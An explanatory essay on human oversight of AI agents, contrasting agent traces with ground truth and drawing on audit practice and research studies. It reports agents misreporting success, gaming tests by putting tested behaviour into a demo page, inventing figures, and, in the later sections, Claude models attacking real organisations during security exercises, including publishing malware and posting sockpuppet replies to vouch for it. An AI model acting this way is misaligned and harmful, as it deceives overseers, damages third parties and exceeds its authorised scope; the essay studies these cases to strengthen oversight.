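# Human oversight of autonomous AI agents: people as an external check, and the limits of reviewing long agent traces

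## What does it mean for a person to be an external check on an AI agent?

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools, reading the results and choosing its next action. Most agents today consist of a large language model and the software that connects it to a browser, a command line or a company's databases. Agents make mistakes, and because they act, their mistakes end up in files, orders and payments. The usual remedy is human oversight, in which a person approves the plan, watches the work or inspects the result. Passi and Singh's *The Oversight Fallacy*, a primer from the research institute Data & Society, lists this "human-in-the-loop" arrangement among the most common ways policymakers and industry leaders describe oversight of AI. Its appeal rests on the idea that a person is outside the agent and can look at the world directly.

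A person who can check an agent's work may not do so. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, a set of user studies from Microsoft, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched twelve people use Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. The screen showed a running text account of the agent's steps next to a live view of the browser. One task was to add a Hawaiian pizza from a restaurant to an online cart, and one participant also asked for garlic puffs and fries. The agent's log listed three items as added, and the participant read this and believed it, although the cart in the browser held only two.

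The trace, the state of the world and the user's wishes usually match, but in this case they did not all match. The trace is the time-ordered record of the agent's reasoning, actions and observations, which laboratories often call a transcript. It showed three items going into the cart, but the cart held two. By then the user wanted three items, although the original request mentioned only a pizza. "Ground truth" means the state of the world and the user's actual wishes, regardless of what the trace shows. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* makes the same distinction between trace and world for engineers who test agents. An agent may end by saying "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether the database contains a reservation.

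A trace can also match the world exactly while the agent misses what the user intended. In another of the Microsoft tasks, the agent compared ticket prices for the Seattle Aquarium on the assumption that the family lived outside Washington State, and only two participants noticed. No one could have checked that assumption on the aquarium's website.

### How an agent's picture of the world builds up

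To see why a wrong entry in a log matters to the agent as well as to its user, it helps to go through the agent loop, the repeated cycle of reasoning, action and observation. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle in Codex, OpenAI's software agent:

1. The software assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request.
2. The model responds to the prompt, either with a final message to the user or with a tool call, such as a request to run a command that lists the files in a folder.
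3. If the response is a tool call, the software executes it and appends the output to the prompt.
4. The model receives the longer prompt and responds again. This goes on until it writes a message without a tool call, for instance "I added the architecture.md you asked for", and control returns to the user.

Each new prompt starts with an exact copy of the previous one and adds to the end. When the prompt gets too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter version. The closing message is also model output, and the stopping rule doesn't compare it with the contents of the folder.

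Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, write the same process down formally. Let g be the user's goal and o₀ what the agent observes at the start. At each step i the agent produces some reasoning rᵢ (where the system records it) and an action aᵢ, and gets back an observation oᵢ. The trace after t steps is

τₜ = (o₀, r₁, a₁, o₁, r₂, a₂, o₂, …, rₜ, aₜ, oₜ)

and the agent draws its next action from

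aₜ₊₁ ~ π( · | g, τₜ).

Here π is the agent's policy, which assigns a probability to every possible next action given the goal and the trace so far (the terms to the right of the bar). The world is not a separate term in the formula, so it can influence the agent only through the observations.

Suppose an agent's trace so far is the same whether the shopping cart holds two items or three. Then the probabilities of its next action are also the same in both cases, including the probability that it announces success. To tell the cases apart, the agent would have to do something that returns a different observation in each, such as opening the cart page. Until it does, a false entry in the trace affects its next action just as a true one would.

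Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, tested how agents act when their trace disagrees with the actual state of the world. They stopped an agent just after it had changed a database in AppWorld, a benchmark built from simulated everyday apps. They then independently varied whether the change was really in the database and whether the confirmation in the trace reported success or failure, and had either gpt-5.5 or claude-sonnet-5 take over. With the change missing, the models completed the whole task in 45% of runs after a truthful failure message and in 28% after a false success message. With the change in place, they completed it in 49% of runs after a truthful success message and in 38% after a false failure message. When the original step had added a row to the database, the false failure message led claude-sonnet-5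 to add it again in about half of its runs. Only the failure message spelled out that no data had changed, and this difference in content may account for part of the gap.

False confirmations may well be rare in ordinary use. In the unaltered AppWorld runs, all 72 writes reported as successful had changed the database. The more common problem seems to be that a confirmation shows only that a value was written, not that it was correct. In a second benchmark, where agents fill in a grid such as a weekly plan, agents declared 1,074 runs finished, and in 393 of those the grid held a wrong value that a receipt had accurately confirmed as set.

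Agents often correct their own errors (Duan and colleagues counted 725 recoveries among 1,403 errors), but a later entry in the trace that contradicts an error doesn't guarantee that they will. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of the runs, the trace contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those, no agent acted on it. The percentages are best treated as rough because an AI model did the annotating.

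In one run they describe, an agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of a code repository. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and for the remaining 81 turns reported that it was still waiting for a reply. Two of its own observations contained evidence that something was wrong.

### What makes a check external

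An external check is a test of an agent's work based on evidence the agent did not produce or select. The agent produces its reasoning, summaries and closing message. The browser generates the screenshots in the trace, but the agent chooses which page to open and how far to scroll, so a screenshot can be accurate and still leave out important information. In a recipe-collecting task in the Microsoft study, most of the wrong results occurred because the agent never scrolled to the section with the missing recipes.

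The argument about the two carts applies to people too. Someone who knows only what is in the trace has to reach the same verdict whether the cart holds three items or two, because the trace is the same in both cases. More care or expertise will not help, but opening the cart will show the difference at once. "A human reviewed it" can therefore mean either that someone read the trace or that someone checked the cart itself. A person who only reads the trace is not an external check on the state of the world, however independent they may be in other respects.

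The first of two qualifications is that users are the authority on what they want. If the trace records the assumption that a family lives outside Washington State, a parent from Seattle can reject it without looking anything up. Reading the trace can therefore be an external check on questions of intent, provided that the reader is the person whose intent is at issue and that the assumption appears in the trace.

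Readers also know things that the agent doesn't. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report on an earlier generation of its models, describes an agent playing Pokémon Blue that spent many hours looking for an item called TEA, which exists only in later remakes. Anyone who knew the original game could have stopped the search after reading only the log. A second instance of the same model read the same context every 25 turns to point out such errors, but it caused some of the agent's fixations itself.

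Financial auditors face a similar problem, since much of what they examine comes from the company under audit. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board's *AS 1105* sets the rules for audit evidence. Under it, evidence from a knowledgeable source independent of the company is generally more reliable than evidence from inside the company, and evidence that auditors obtain directly is more reliable than evidence they obtain indirectly. Asking the company's staff is not enough by itself. When the company passes on electronic information it received from outsiders, the auditor has to test whether the company modified it, or test the company's controls over it.

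This applies fairly directly to agents. Asking an agent whether it has finished is like questioning the staff, and a screenshot in the trace is like an outsider's document that arrived by way of the company. Opening the cart gives direct evidence. Under the standard, though, even direct observation covers only the moment at which it takes place. A cart with three items at noon may have two by the time of payment.

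Independent access to the world may matter a good deal in practice. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examines simulated customer-service conversations for "false success", where an agent claims to have completed a task but the state of the system shows otherwise. False success made up 45% of failures in the airline setting and 48% in the retail setting, where only the agent could change the records. It made up 3% in a telecom setting, where the simulated customer could also verify the state of things. The paper makes no causal claim, which seems right, since there was only one setting of this kind and troubleshooting a phone differs from changing a flight in other ways. The customer was also a piece of software, so the figures don't show how well people would use such access.

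People who check an agent's results against the world still need its trace. Passi and Singh spent time in a computational biology laboratory that was testing agents on routine analyses. One agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The accepted method is to compute an average for each fly and then average across the group. The agent instead used a single fly to represent them all. By luck, that fly was close to the group average, so the final numbers fell within the permitted tolerance, and a check of the output alone would have passed the work. The scientists wanted a sound method as well as a number, and they found the shortcut only when they went back over the agent's steps.

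Finding an error helps only if something changes as a result. If the agent carries on with the task, a person's correction reaches it as a new entry in the trace, like everything else. On the grid benchmark, Pakhomov and colleagues appended a truthful note, in the user's role, that named the agent's mistaken step and gave the correct value. Agents then got 66% of the next few outstanding values right, against 51% after a note without content. Most of the gain came at the value named in the note. When the researchers instead rewrote the history so that the agent appeared to have entered the correct value all along, but left the wrong value in the grid, performance fell to 44%, from 50% with no intervention.

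### Before, during and after a run

A checkpoint is a point at which someone inspects an agent's work and can change or stop it. Passi and Singh sort oversight by when it happens. Steering comes before the run, when the user sets the task, limits and permissions. Real-time monitoring happens while the agent works, and post-hoc auditing after it has finished. Magentic-UI supports all three by letting users edit the plan, take over the browser or approve consequential actions mid-run, and review a summary with the final answer.

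A person can check different things at each of these moments. Before the run, there is no trace and the agent hasn't changed anything, so the person mainly compares the plan with the user's intent. A user who lives in Seattle could say so at this point. But users may not yet know everything they want; several participants in the Microsoft study changed their goals after seeing partial results. During the run, the person can check both the trace and the agent's effects on the world, but has to keep up as both change. After the run, both have stopped changing and a reviewer can take as long as necessary, but some actions can no longer be undone. Nobody could have told from the plan that the item would be missing, but someone watching the browser at the right moment could have seen it, and anyone who opened the cart before paying would have noticed easily.

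Passi and Singh argue that effective oversight requires adequate knowledge of what the system can and cannot do, sufficient observation of its actions, meaningful control over its behaviour, and timely intervention when it fails. The participant with the pizza order was fairly well placed by this standard. Anybody could judge the task, the live browser was on the same screen as the log, and the participant could have taken over the browser at any time, yet the error still got through. Access to the world makes an external check possible, but what else is needed for a person to be a sufficient check on an agent, one who finds the errors that matter while there is still time to act on them?

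## Why can't an agent just check its own work?

People are slow and they overlook things, as the pizza order showed, so an obvious alternative is to have the agent do the checking. Many agents already do some of it. A software agent will typically write code, write tests for the code, run them and keep editing until they pass. Panayotov (2026), in *A loop needs a ground truth*, describes how this can go wrong. An agent received a two-line description of a task, wrote a set of tests and then wrote code that passed them all. The tests were only the agent's guess at what Panayotov wanted, and the guess was wrong. Panayotov calls a passing result of this kind "an echo". (The post promotes a tool that generates tests from a specification a person has approved, but the argument doesn't depend on the tool.)

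Suppose an agent misunderstands what the user wants, then writes both the code and the tests based on that misunderstanding. If the code passes, that shows only that it matches the agent's interpretation, not that the interpretation matches what the user wants. Rerunning the tests, or writing more from the same interpretation, won't reveal the mistake.

A standard formula from probability theory gives the value of a passing test:

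odds(right | pass) = [P(pass | right) / P(pass | wrong)] × odds(right)

"Right" means that the work does what the user wants, and the fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. If the code and its tests are based on the same wrong guess about what the user wants, the code passes about as often as it would if the guess were right. The ratio is then close to 1, so a pass barely changes the odds that the work is right.

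This applies only to mistakes that the tests and the code share. An agent that understands the request but gets a calculation backwards will probably see its own test fail, because the agent chooses the expected value but the computer produces the actual one by running the code. A self-written test is therefore a partly external check. How useful such tests are in practice depends on how many of the agent's errors appear in both the tests and the code.

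### What a passing self-test is worth

Coding agents seem to miss many of their own errors. *FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten of them on 73 tasks that involved building a software feature and then extending it, in two to ten stages. Hidden tests checked the work after every stage, but the agents never saw the results, so they had to find any earlier errors themselves. They passed the first stage in 62.7% of runs and ended with a correct whole feature in 28.5%. The strongest agent, which ran on Claude Opus 5.5, reached 83.6% and 49.3%.

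The agent's last test of its own work passed in 73.8% of stages. Only 52.7% of those stages also passed the hidden tests of the new behaviour, compared with 50.4% of all stages, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 1.1 in the formula above. A passing self-test was an even less reliable sign of success when the previous stage had failed. Only 24.5% of the stages with a passing self-test then passed the hidden tests.

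Agents failed to notice the earlier error in 94.9% of the stages that came after a failure. They noticed it in 50 stages and repaired it in 34 of those, which suggests that detecting errors is harder than repairing them. AI models assigned these labels, and a human check matched them in 56 of 60 cases. Failing self-tests didn't help much. In 321 of the 367 stages that ended with one, the agent blamed the failure on something unrelated or on a fault that already existed. It could have checked this explanation by running the same test on the code from the start of the stage, but did so in only 23 of the 321.

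Some of the agents' tests covered every requirement and passed even though the code was wrong. Wang and colleagues examined 60 stages where this happened, none of which followed a failed stage. The specification explicitly stated the correct behaviour in 34 of them, and in the rest it could be inferred from the specification or the existing code. The agent had the information it needed but built and tested for different behaviour.

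Writing more tests may not help an agent get its work right. In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested four models on 500 real software issues, changing the prompt to encourage or discourage new test files. The number of issues solved changed by at most 13 per model, and none of the differences was statistically significant. In the runs with the unmodified prompt, GPT-5.2 wrote test files for 2.4% of the issues and solved 71.8%, while Kimi K2 Thinking wrote them for 97.6% and solved 63.4%. The models, which are now older ones, could also run tests that the projects' developers had written, so the result concerns the value of adding self-written tests to a project that may already have better ones.

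### Thinking again

An agent can also check its work without running anything, by rereading its answer and looking for faults, but early results were discouraging. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested what they called intrinsic self-correction, in which models answer a question, review the answer and answer again without outside feedback. GPT-4's accuracy on grade-school maths problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and to 89.0% after two. When the researchers used the correct answers to stop the process as soon as the model was right, accuracy rose to 97.5%. GPT-4 could correct some of its wrong answers, but it couldn't identify which answers were wrong.

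That finding no longer holds as a general claim about language models. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) reports that models, even those without special training for long reasoning, could recover from errors that researchers had inserted into their reasoning. The benchmark *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) found gains from self-correction both with and without outside resources, with more consistent results when models used outside resources.

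The gains from self-correction depend on the task. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested five models and saw the most consistent improvement on satisfiability problems, where the model has to find true-or-false values that make a logical formula true. Solutions are hard to find but easy to check by putting the values into the formula. A second pass removed about 66% of the models' errors on average and made a correct answer wrong in at most 2.1% of problems. On a set of multiple-choice reasoning questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected 12.75% of its answers but made 13.25% wrong, so its accuracy fell slightly. Gemini 3 Pro made small gains on both kinds of problem, but it had few errors to correct.

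An agent can check a proposed answer to a satisfiability problem using only the problem itself, but to check what is in a shopping cart, it has to look it up. Better reasoning should therefore help an agent mainly with errors it can detect from the information in its context, such as the misread specifications in FeatureArc.

Models also seem to treat an error differently when it appears as their own. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, put the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own answer, and defined the model's "blind spot" as

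1 − P(correct | error in the model's answer) / P(correct | same error in the user's message).

Here "correct" means the model still reaches the right final answer. A value of 0 means the model recovers equally often no matter who appears to have made the error, and a value of 1 means it never recovers when the error is its own. The average across 14 openly available models not specially trained for reasoning was 64.5%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, so the models often knew how to correct the error but failed to do so. This could matter a good deal for an agent, since most of what it reads late in a run is text it wrote earlier.

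Showing a model its work under someone else's name does not solve the problem. Tsui took errors that models had made naturally and failed to correct, and presented them as the user's. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The errors that survive in an agent's work are disproportionately the ones it finds hard to detect.

### When an agent can manage without a person

An agent can get plenty of outside feedback that doesn't come from a person. A compiler, the program that translates code into a form a computer can run, rejects code that breaks the rules of the language, whatever the agent expected. Tests written by another programmer reflect that programmer's reading of the task. A live shopping website shows what is actually in the cart. All of these can be external checks as defined in the previous section, and an agent can use them to correct many errors by itself.

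Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026), in *Building to the Test*, show both the benefit and a limit of outside tests. They asked two agents to rebuild a data table for web pages as a library, a set of parts that other programmers could use in their own applications. In six runs the agents had only their own tests, and their libraries later passed between 148 and 189 of the researchers' 222 tests. In twelve more runs the agents could run the researchers' tests as they worked but couldn't read the test code. The agents ran those tests in eleven of the twelve runs, and in all eleven the final library passed 221 or 222 of them.

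The tests needed a demonstration page to run on. In seven of those eleven runs, the agent built some or all of the tested behaviour into the page and left the matching part of the library unused or missing. One agent delivered no library, yet its closing message listed the table's features as finished and gave the perfect-looking test result. The tests were accurate about everything they measured, but none measured whether the page used the library, which the researchers had asked for.

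An agent can correct itself without a person if three conditions hold: some source of feedback returns a different result when the error is present, the agent consults that source, and it changes course when the result is bad. A compiler error during a coding task usually meets all three. A misunderstanding of what the user wants often fails the first, because nobody has written a test for it. The agents in FeatureArc that explained away their failing tests failed the third, and that kind of failure can have much worse consequences than a broken software feature.

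### The four Anthropic incidents

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' computer systems during security tests. The incidents were found by searching stored traces. The tests were "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which the model gets a fictional scenario and has to break into a target machine and retrieve a piece of secret information. Anthropic told the model in its prompts that it had no internet access and, in at least the first three cases, that its surroundings were a simulation. But a misconfiguration had left the machines connected to the internet. Neither Anthropic nor the outside firm that built the exercises knew about this, according to Anthropic's earlier account of three of the incidents, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

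The prompts also did not limit where the model could look for the secret. As is normal in such tests, the models ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic adds to its released products. The incidents involved seven runs, each with about 10 to 34 hours of active work and no person taking part.

Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software in a public code repository. The repository removed it in less than an hour, but fifteen outside systems had already installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's live database. Early in the run, the model wrote in its reasoning that this would be a real attack, and "NOT okay", if the internet were real. It then concluded that the internet was a simulation, partly because the date on the machines was in 2026. When outside security scanners began to install the software, the model described them as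 part of the exercise.

Claude Opus 4.7 spent most of its session attacking its intended target, a fictional company, without success. It then came across a real company with almost the same name and attacked that instead. This happened in four runs, all against the same real company. In the run Anthropic studied most closely, the model downloaded users' data and deleted an account.

The third incident involved an internal research model that Anthropic considers about as capable as Mythos 5. The test environment automatically shut down the model's target after 24 hours. The model went looking for it, reached the internet and ran experiments to test whether what it had reached was real. It concluded that this was a complete replica, then broke into an unrelated company's systems. Later, it recognised a real company's name, declared the company out of bounds and stopped.

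In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to end the exercise. The command for ending it didn't work because of a second misconfiguration. The model tried to give up seven more times during the run. Between attempts, it broke into a third party's machine and read one person's personal information. Anthropic has studied this case in less depth than the others.

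### The same evidence in and out of context

Unlike the agent with the pizza order, whose log contained nothing to show that an item was missing, these models received evidence for hours that the internet was real. To test whether Mythos 5 could recognise this evidence, Anthropic showed fresh instances of the model each tool output from the incident by itself and asked whether it pointed to a real or a simulated system. They judged 79% of the outputs to be probably real. In its reasoning during the incident, the model had clearly treated the evidence as real in only three cases, or about 1%. It had described the output as part of the simulation in 72% of cases and hadn't addressed the question in the remaining 27%.

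The gap between 79% and 1% overstates the effect, because the fresh instances had to answer a question that the research model was free to ignore. A fairer comparison covers the period when the research model was trying to work out whether the internet was real. In its reasoning at the time, it treated 31% of the evidence as a sign of a real system, while fresh instances treated 66% of it that way.

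Some of this difference may be legitimate. A model whose operators have told it that there is no internet has a reason to expect imitations, and security exercises often contain realistic detail. In the formula above, "real" starts with low odds because of the operators' statement, and each new piece of evidence multiplies those odds by its likelihood ratio. Enough evidence should overcome even very low starting odds. But a perfect replica of the internet would return whatever the real internet returns, so every ratio against that hypothesis is 1 and no observation can count against it. The research model ended up close to this hypothesis, though it could have recognized from the start that hardly anyone could build such a replica.

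The operators' false statement can't explain everything, though. Anthropic also paused the Mythos 5 trace at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. The share of answers acknowledging that they might reached about 88% around action 70, shortly after the model had committed to publishing the software, then fell to about 15% by action 250. The false statement had been there throughout, and the evidence that the internet was real had grown. The most likely cause of the decline seems to be the model's own growing record of acting as if it were in a simulation.

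Twice during the run, the software replaced the long context with a shorter version. The share of acknowledgements fell to near zero after the first replacement and jumped to about 40% after the second, even though the model was still working on the same task. The model's judgment about the outside world therefore depended heavily on its context.

### What it took to stop them

Anthropic then edited the traces and reran the models from chosen points to see which edits changed what they did. The three models it studied in depth differed in what they had got wrong and in what it took to stop them.

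| Model | What its reasoning said about the target | Edit with little or no effect on its actions | Edit that stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | It was part of a simulated internet | Signs that the system was real: about 45% of replays went ahead with or without them | A line stating that the host was live on the public internet and not an imitation: no replay published the software by the original route |
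| Internal research model | It belonged to a replica of the internet | A neutral sentence in its own reasoning: the model stopped in 14% of replays, compared with 5.5% before | A sentence in its own reasoning stating that the situation was real: it stopped in every replay |
| Opus 4.7 | It was a real company that was taking part in the exercise | A record showing that the business was years old: 67% of replays acted against it, compared with 69% before | A note from the operators forbidding access: no replay continued |

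The Mythos 5 result is the most troubling of these. When the model was about to commit to its plan, the added signs of reality raised the share of replays in which it wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead just as often. Only an unambiguous statement changed what it did, and even then it looked for a simulated place to publish the software in 22% of replays.

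The research model did better than Mythos 5 in that it at least tried to find out the truth, but it rarely stopped by itself. It gave up its attack unprompted in the original run, yet in replays from that point it did so within ten actions only about one time in eighteen. It stopped far more readily when it had an acceptable way out. When Anthropic added an instruction that the model could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed, it ended the task in every replay within four turns of finding its target gone.

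Opus 4.7 correctly understood the environment it was acting in but was wrong about its permissions. It said yes in 75% of cases when asked whether it was authorised to enter the company's system. When asked who had given the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's systems, it acknowledged every time that its actions were not permitted. The information it needed to answer correctly was in its context, but it raised the question in its own reasoning in only 1.5% of replays.

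Anthropic also tested a reminder, sent in the user's role, that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped at once in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing in its context, but stopped in only 40% when three turns of its own activity followed the reminder. The other two models showed the same pattern. People who supervise an agent by sending it messages may therefore find that a correction loses much of its effect within a few steps.

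These figures are all somewhat uncertain because the replays began in the middle of traces that already contained the model's earlier misconduct, another model made up the outside systems' responses, and AI graders counted the outcomes. The contrasts between conditions are more trustworthy than any single rate. Later models appear to do better. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. Whenever either of the two newer models took such an action, it had correctly described its surroundings as simulated.

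### The error came from the operators

An agent's first observations usually come from the people who set the task, and the agent has good reason to trust them. In these incidents, they were wrong about a simple fact. Anthropic at first attributed the incidents mainly to this error but later withdrew that view. Similar behaviour can occur without such an error. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers tests in which the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, had deliberately switched on internet access. Mythos 5 still took actions beyond the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs, and those actions affected real people and organisations.

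The false statement is still a problem for human oversight. If one of the models had asked whether it was on the real internet, the operators would presumably have said no, because they believed it wasn't. Someone from the same team who read "this is a simulation" in the trace would have seen nothing wrong. Users are the authority on what they want, as the previous section described, but what they say about the state of a network still has to be checked. In its July account, Anthropic wrote that carefully validating the internet connections before the tests began would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

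## How can a reviewer get facts that do not come from the agent?

Testing a network connection takes a few minutes once somebody thinks to do it. Other facts take much longer to establish, and some aren't in any computer system. Still, reviewers have good reason to look beyond the agent's own report. On AppWorld, the benchmark of simulated apps described earlier, Advani found that false success made up 75.8% of failures among agents that explicitly signal when they have finished. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 20,574 real coding sessions in which inaccurate self-reporting made up 22.58% of the episodes of misaligned behaviour.

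### Four kinds of missing fact

An agent may lack facts about the state of the world, the user's intent, whether an action is authorised, and how things turned out later.

The state of the world includes the items in a cart, the balance of an account and whether a machine can reach the internet. A person learns such facts by looking, or from someone who has looked. These facts can change during a run. In one task from *AGIBenchmark* (2026), which tests agents in simulated workplaces, a delivery record changes while the agent is matching invoices, so one invoice now charges for too many units.

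Users usually know what they want, though their idea of a correct result can shift once they see one. A reviewer who isn't the user has to ask the user or work from the original request, and may know no more than the agent does about what the user intended.

Permission is a separate matter, since a manager may want a payment to go out today and still need a second signature. The reviewer can find out what is permitted from a written policy or from whoever owns the system or the money. People can also tell the agent in advance what it may do. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks outside testers to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims about the set-up ("You do not have internet access"). The instruction still applies if a misconfigured network makes the claim false.

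Nobody knows at the time of review whether a software fix will cause a crash next month. The reviewer can wait for the outcome or look at how similar work has turned out.

### Seven ways to check

The quickest check is to open the live system instead of reading the agent's summary of it. This takes a login and perhaps a minute or two per item. But the reviewer sees only the current state. A correct entry doesn't show whether the agent used a sound method, and an error that somebody has since overwritten won't be visible.

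To find out what the agent did along the way, the reviewer needs a log that the agent can't write to, such as a record of network traffic on a separate machine. If the agent can edit the entries, the log is no more reliable than the agent's own account. Setting up the log takes engineering work, and a person or a program has to read it. An alert based on the log can reach a reviewer within seconds, but if nobody reads the log, it may be no use for months. The log covers only the events its designers chose to record, and it doesn't show whether anyone had allowed what the agent did.

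Tests and acceptance criteria written beforehand by someone other than the agent take time to prepare, but then give results almost immediately. They also define success before the agent's output can influence anyone's opinion. They miss whatever their author didn't think of. In one case from *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), an agent's work passed 225 tests and the agent reported "Done", but it had put the work on a new branch (a separate line of development) instead of the one the user's request concerned. The tests checked the code, so they couldn't detect that it was on the wrong branch.

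A reviewer can also repeat a sample of the work. The PCAOB, the American audit board, distinguishes recalculation, which checks the arithmetic, from reperformance, in which auditors independently repeat a procedure. A larger sample takes more effort, and the check takes as long as a person needs to redo the work. It misses errors outside the sample and errors that the reviewer repeats, perhaps because both reviewer and agent followed the same ambiguous instructions.

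People affected by an agent's work may know things that no system contains. Auditors have a formal procedure for asking people outside the company they are auditing, set out in PCAOB's *AS 2310*. They choose the items to ask about, send the requests themselves and receive the replies directly, so that the company has less chance to alter anything. A blank form that asks for a balance may give more reliable evidence than one that asks the other party to agree with a stated figure, but fewer people may return it. The same precautions make sense with agents, because an agent that writes the questions and passes on the answers is selecting the evidence. Replies can take days or weeks. Some people never answer, and someone who gains from an error may not mention it.

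A person has to check other facts on site, for example by counting the boxes in a warehouse. This takes travel and working hours, and may take days to arrange. A count shows that the boxes existed on that day, but not who owns them. A reviewer can also watch people at work, but the PCAOB points out that they may work differently because someone is watching.

Data on later outcomes are often easy to get, since many companies already collect complaints, refunds and crash reports, but the data can take months to arrive. A good outcome also doesn't prove that the work was good, as with the fruit-fly analysis that came out right by luck. And the data cover only what happened, so if an agent turns down a job applicant, nobody learns how well that person would have done the job.

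### An agent reports that it has reconciled 500 invoices

Suppose a company's agent has to compare 500 supplier invoices with the purchase orders and delivery records, post the matching ones to the ledger and list the discrepancies. It reports that it has reconciled all 500. *AGIBenchmark* contains a version of this task with six invoices. When the agent posts the first one, the system returns "submitted", and the agent has to look in the ledger to find out what happened to the invoice.

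A reviewer can use the trace to refute the agent's report, for instance if it shows that the agent opened only 430 of the invoices, but can't confirm the report from the trace alone, because the agent may have invented some of the figures. In *BankerToolBench* (2026), a benchmark of investment-banking tasks, an agent noted that it needed sourced data, looked for some, and then made up the missing figures, which looked correct in the finished work.

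The ledger shows whether the 500 entries exist, along with their amounts and status. This is external evidence that the postings went through, but not that the amounts are right, because the agent entered them.

The bank statement shows how much money left the company, when, and to which account. The reviewer should open it on the bank's website rather than rely on a copy in the agent's folder. A payment on the statement doesn't prove that the company owed the money or that the goods arrived, and unpaid invoices don't appear on it.

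A supplier can confirm over the phone that it issued an invoice and received the payment, and can mention other invoices that the company seems to have missed. The reviewer should take the phone number from the company's existing files, since a forged invoice may list the forger's number. Under PCAOB rules, an oral reply alone does not count as a response, so an auditor would need the answer in writing or evidence from elsewhere.

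Each source exposes different errors:

| What went wrong | Agent's trace | Ledger | Bank statement | Supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The system returned "submitted" but never posted the invoice | Only if the agent looked again | Yes | Only as a missing payment | Only once payment is late |
| The warehouse rejected some units after the agent had read the delivery record | No | No | No | Perhaps, if the units went back |
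| The company paid the same invoice twice | Perhaps | Perhaps | Yes | Yes, if the supplier is honest |
| The money went to a stranger's account | No | No | Yes, if the reviewer knows the right account | Yes |
| An invoice never reached the agent | No | No | No | Yes |

None of the four sources reliably shows the rejected units. To find them, the reviewer has to open the current delivery record or ask the warehouse.

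Software can compare the whole ledger with the bank's records in minutes, but contacting every supplier would take far too long. The reviewer will probably pick a random sample. If k of N invoices are wrong and the reviewer checks n of them, the probability of missing every wrong one is

P(miss) = C(N − k, n) / C(N, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With 10 wrong invoices among the 500, a sample of 50 misses all of them about 35% of the time. To get that below 5%, the reviewer has to check about 130. If only one invoice is wrong, a sample of 50 misses it 90% of the time, however large the sum. Auditors therefore also pick items deliberately, such as every invoice above a certain amount, though the PCAOB warns that they can't project the results from hand-picked items onto the rest.

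A report of 500 matches with no discrepancies should raise some suspicion, because the agent may have forced some of the matches. *FinBalance* (2026), an accounting benchmark, includes sets of documents that contradict each other and describes such contradictions as routine in real reconciliation work. The right response to these sets is to report the contradiction instead of producing a balance sheet.

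### The UK AI Security Institute incident

In July 2026 people with no access to an agent's trace stopped one of its attacks. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers the tests from the end of the previous section, 122 runs of a security exercise in which seven models had to solve challenges on simulated networks. The Institute had allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent submitted harmful code to a public software project, and its maintainer refused the code. The Institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

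The maintainer could see the proposed code and the public discussion about it. According to Reuters (2026), a computer science student named Sinan Can Demir had warned there that the code contained hidden malware. Two other accounts, both controlled by the agent, replied that it was harmless. They looked like two people who independently disagreed with Demir. The trace, which would have shown where the replies came from, was on the Institute's machines.

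Demir told Reuters that the replies made him wonder whether he was wrongly accusing someone. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) reports that he then ran the code in an isolated environment and used Anthropic's Claude chatbot to help assess it, which confirmed his suspicion. The maintainer agreed that the code was malicious and rejected it "for security reasons". Neither of them needed to know who had written the code, because the number of accounts vouching for it doesn't change what it does when it runs.

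UK AISI considered the margin narrow because in several cases the outcome depended on human vigilance, with no technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent. The Reuters account makes it look even narrower. Demir was there only because more than 20 internships had rejected him over the summer and he wanted to build his portfolio. Reuters could not reach the maintainer, so it is unclear whether the maintainer would have spotted the malware without the warning.

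The Institute's own staff also learned of the attack from outside the trace. On 28 July their general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system, and they stopped every run within an hour. But the unsanctioned activity had started on 25 July. The Institute has since said that monitoring designed for the exercise could have flagged or blocked it sooner.

### Do people hold facts that the agent cannot?

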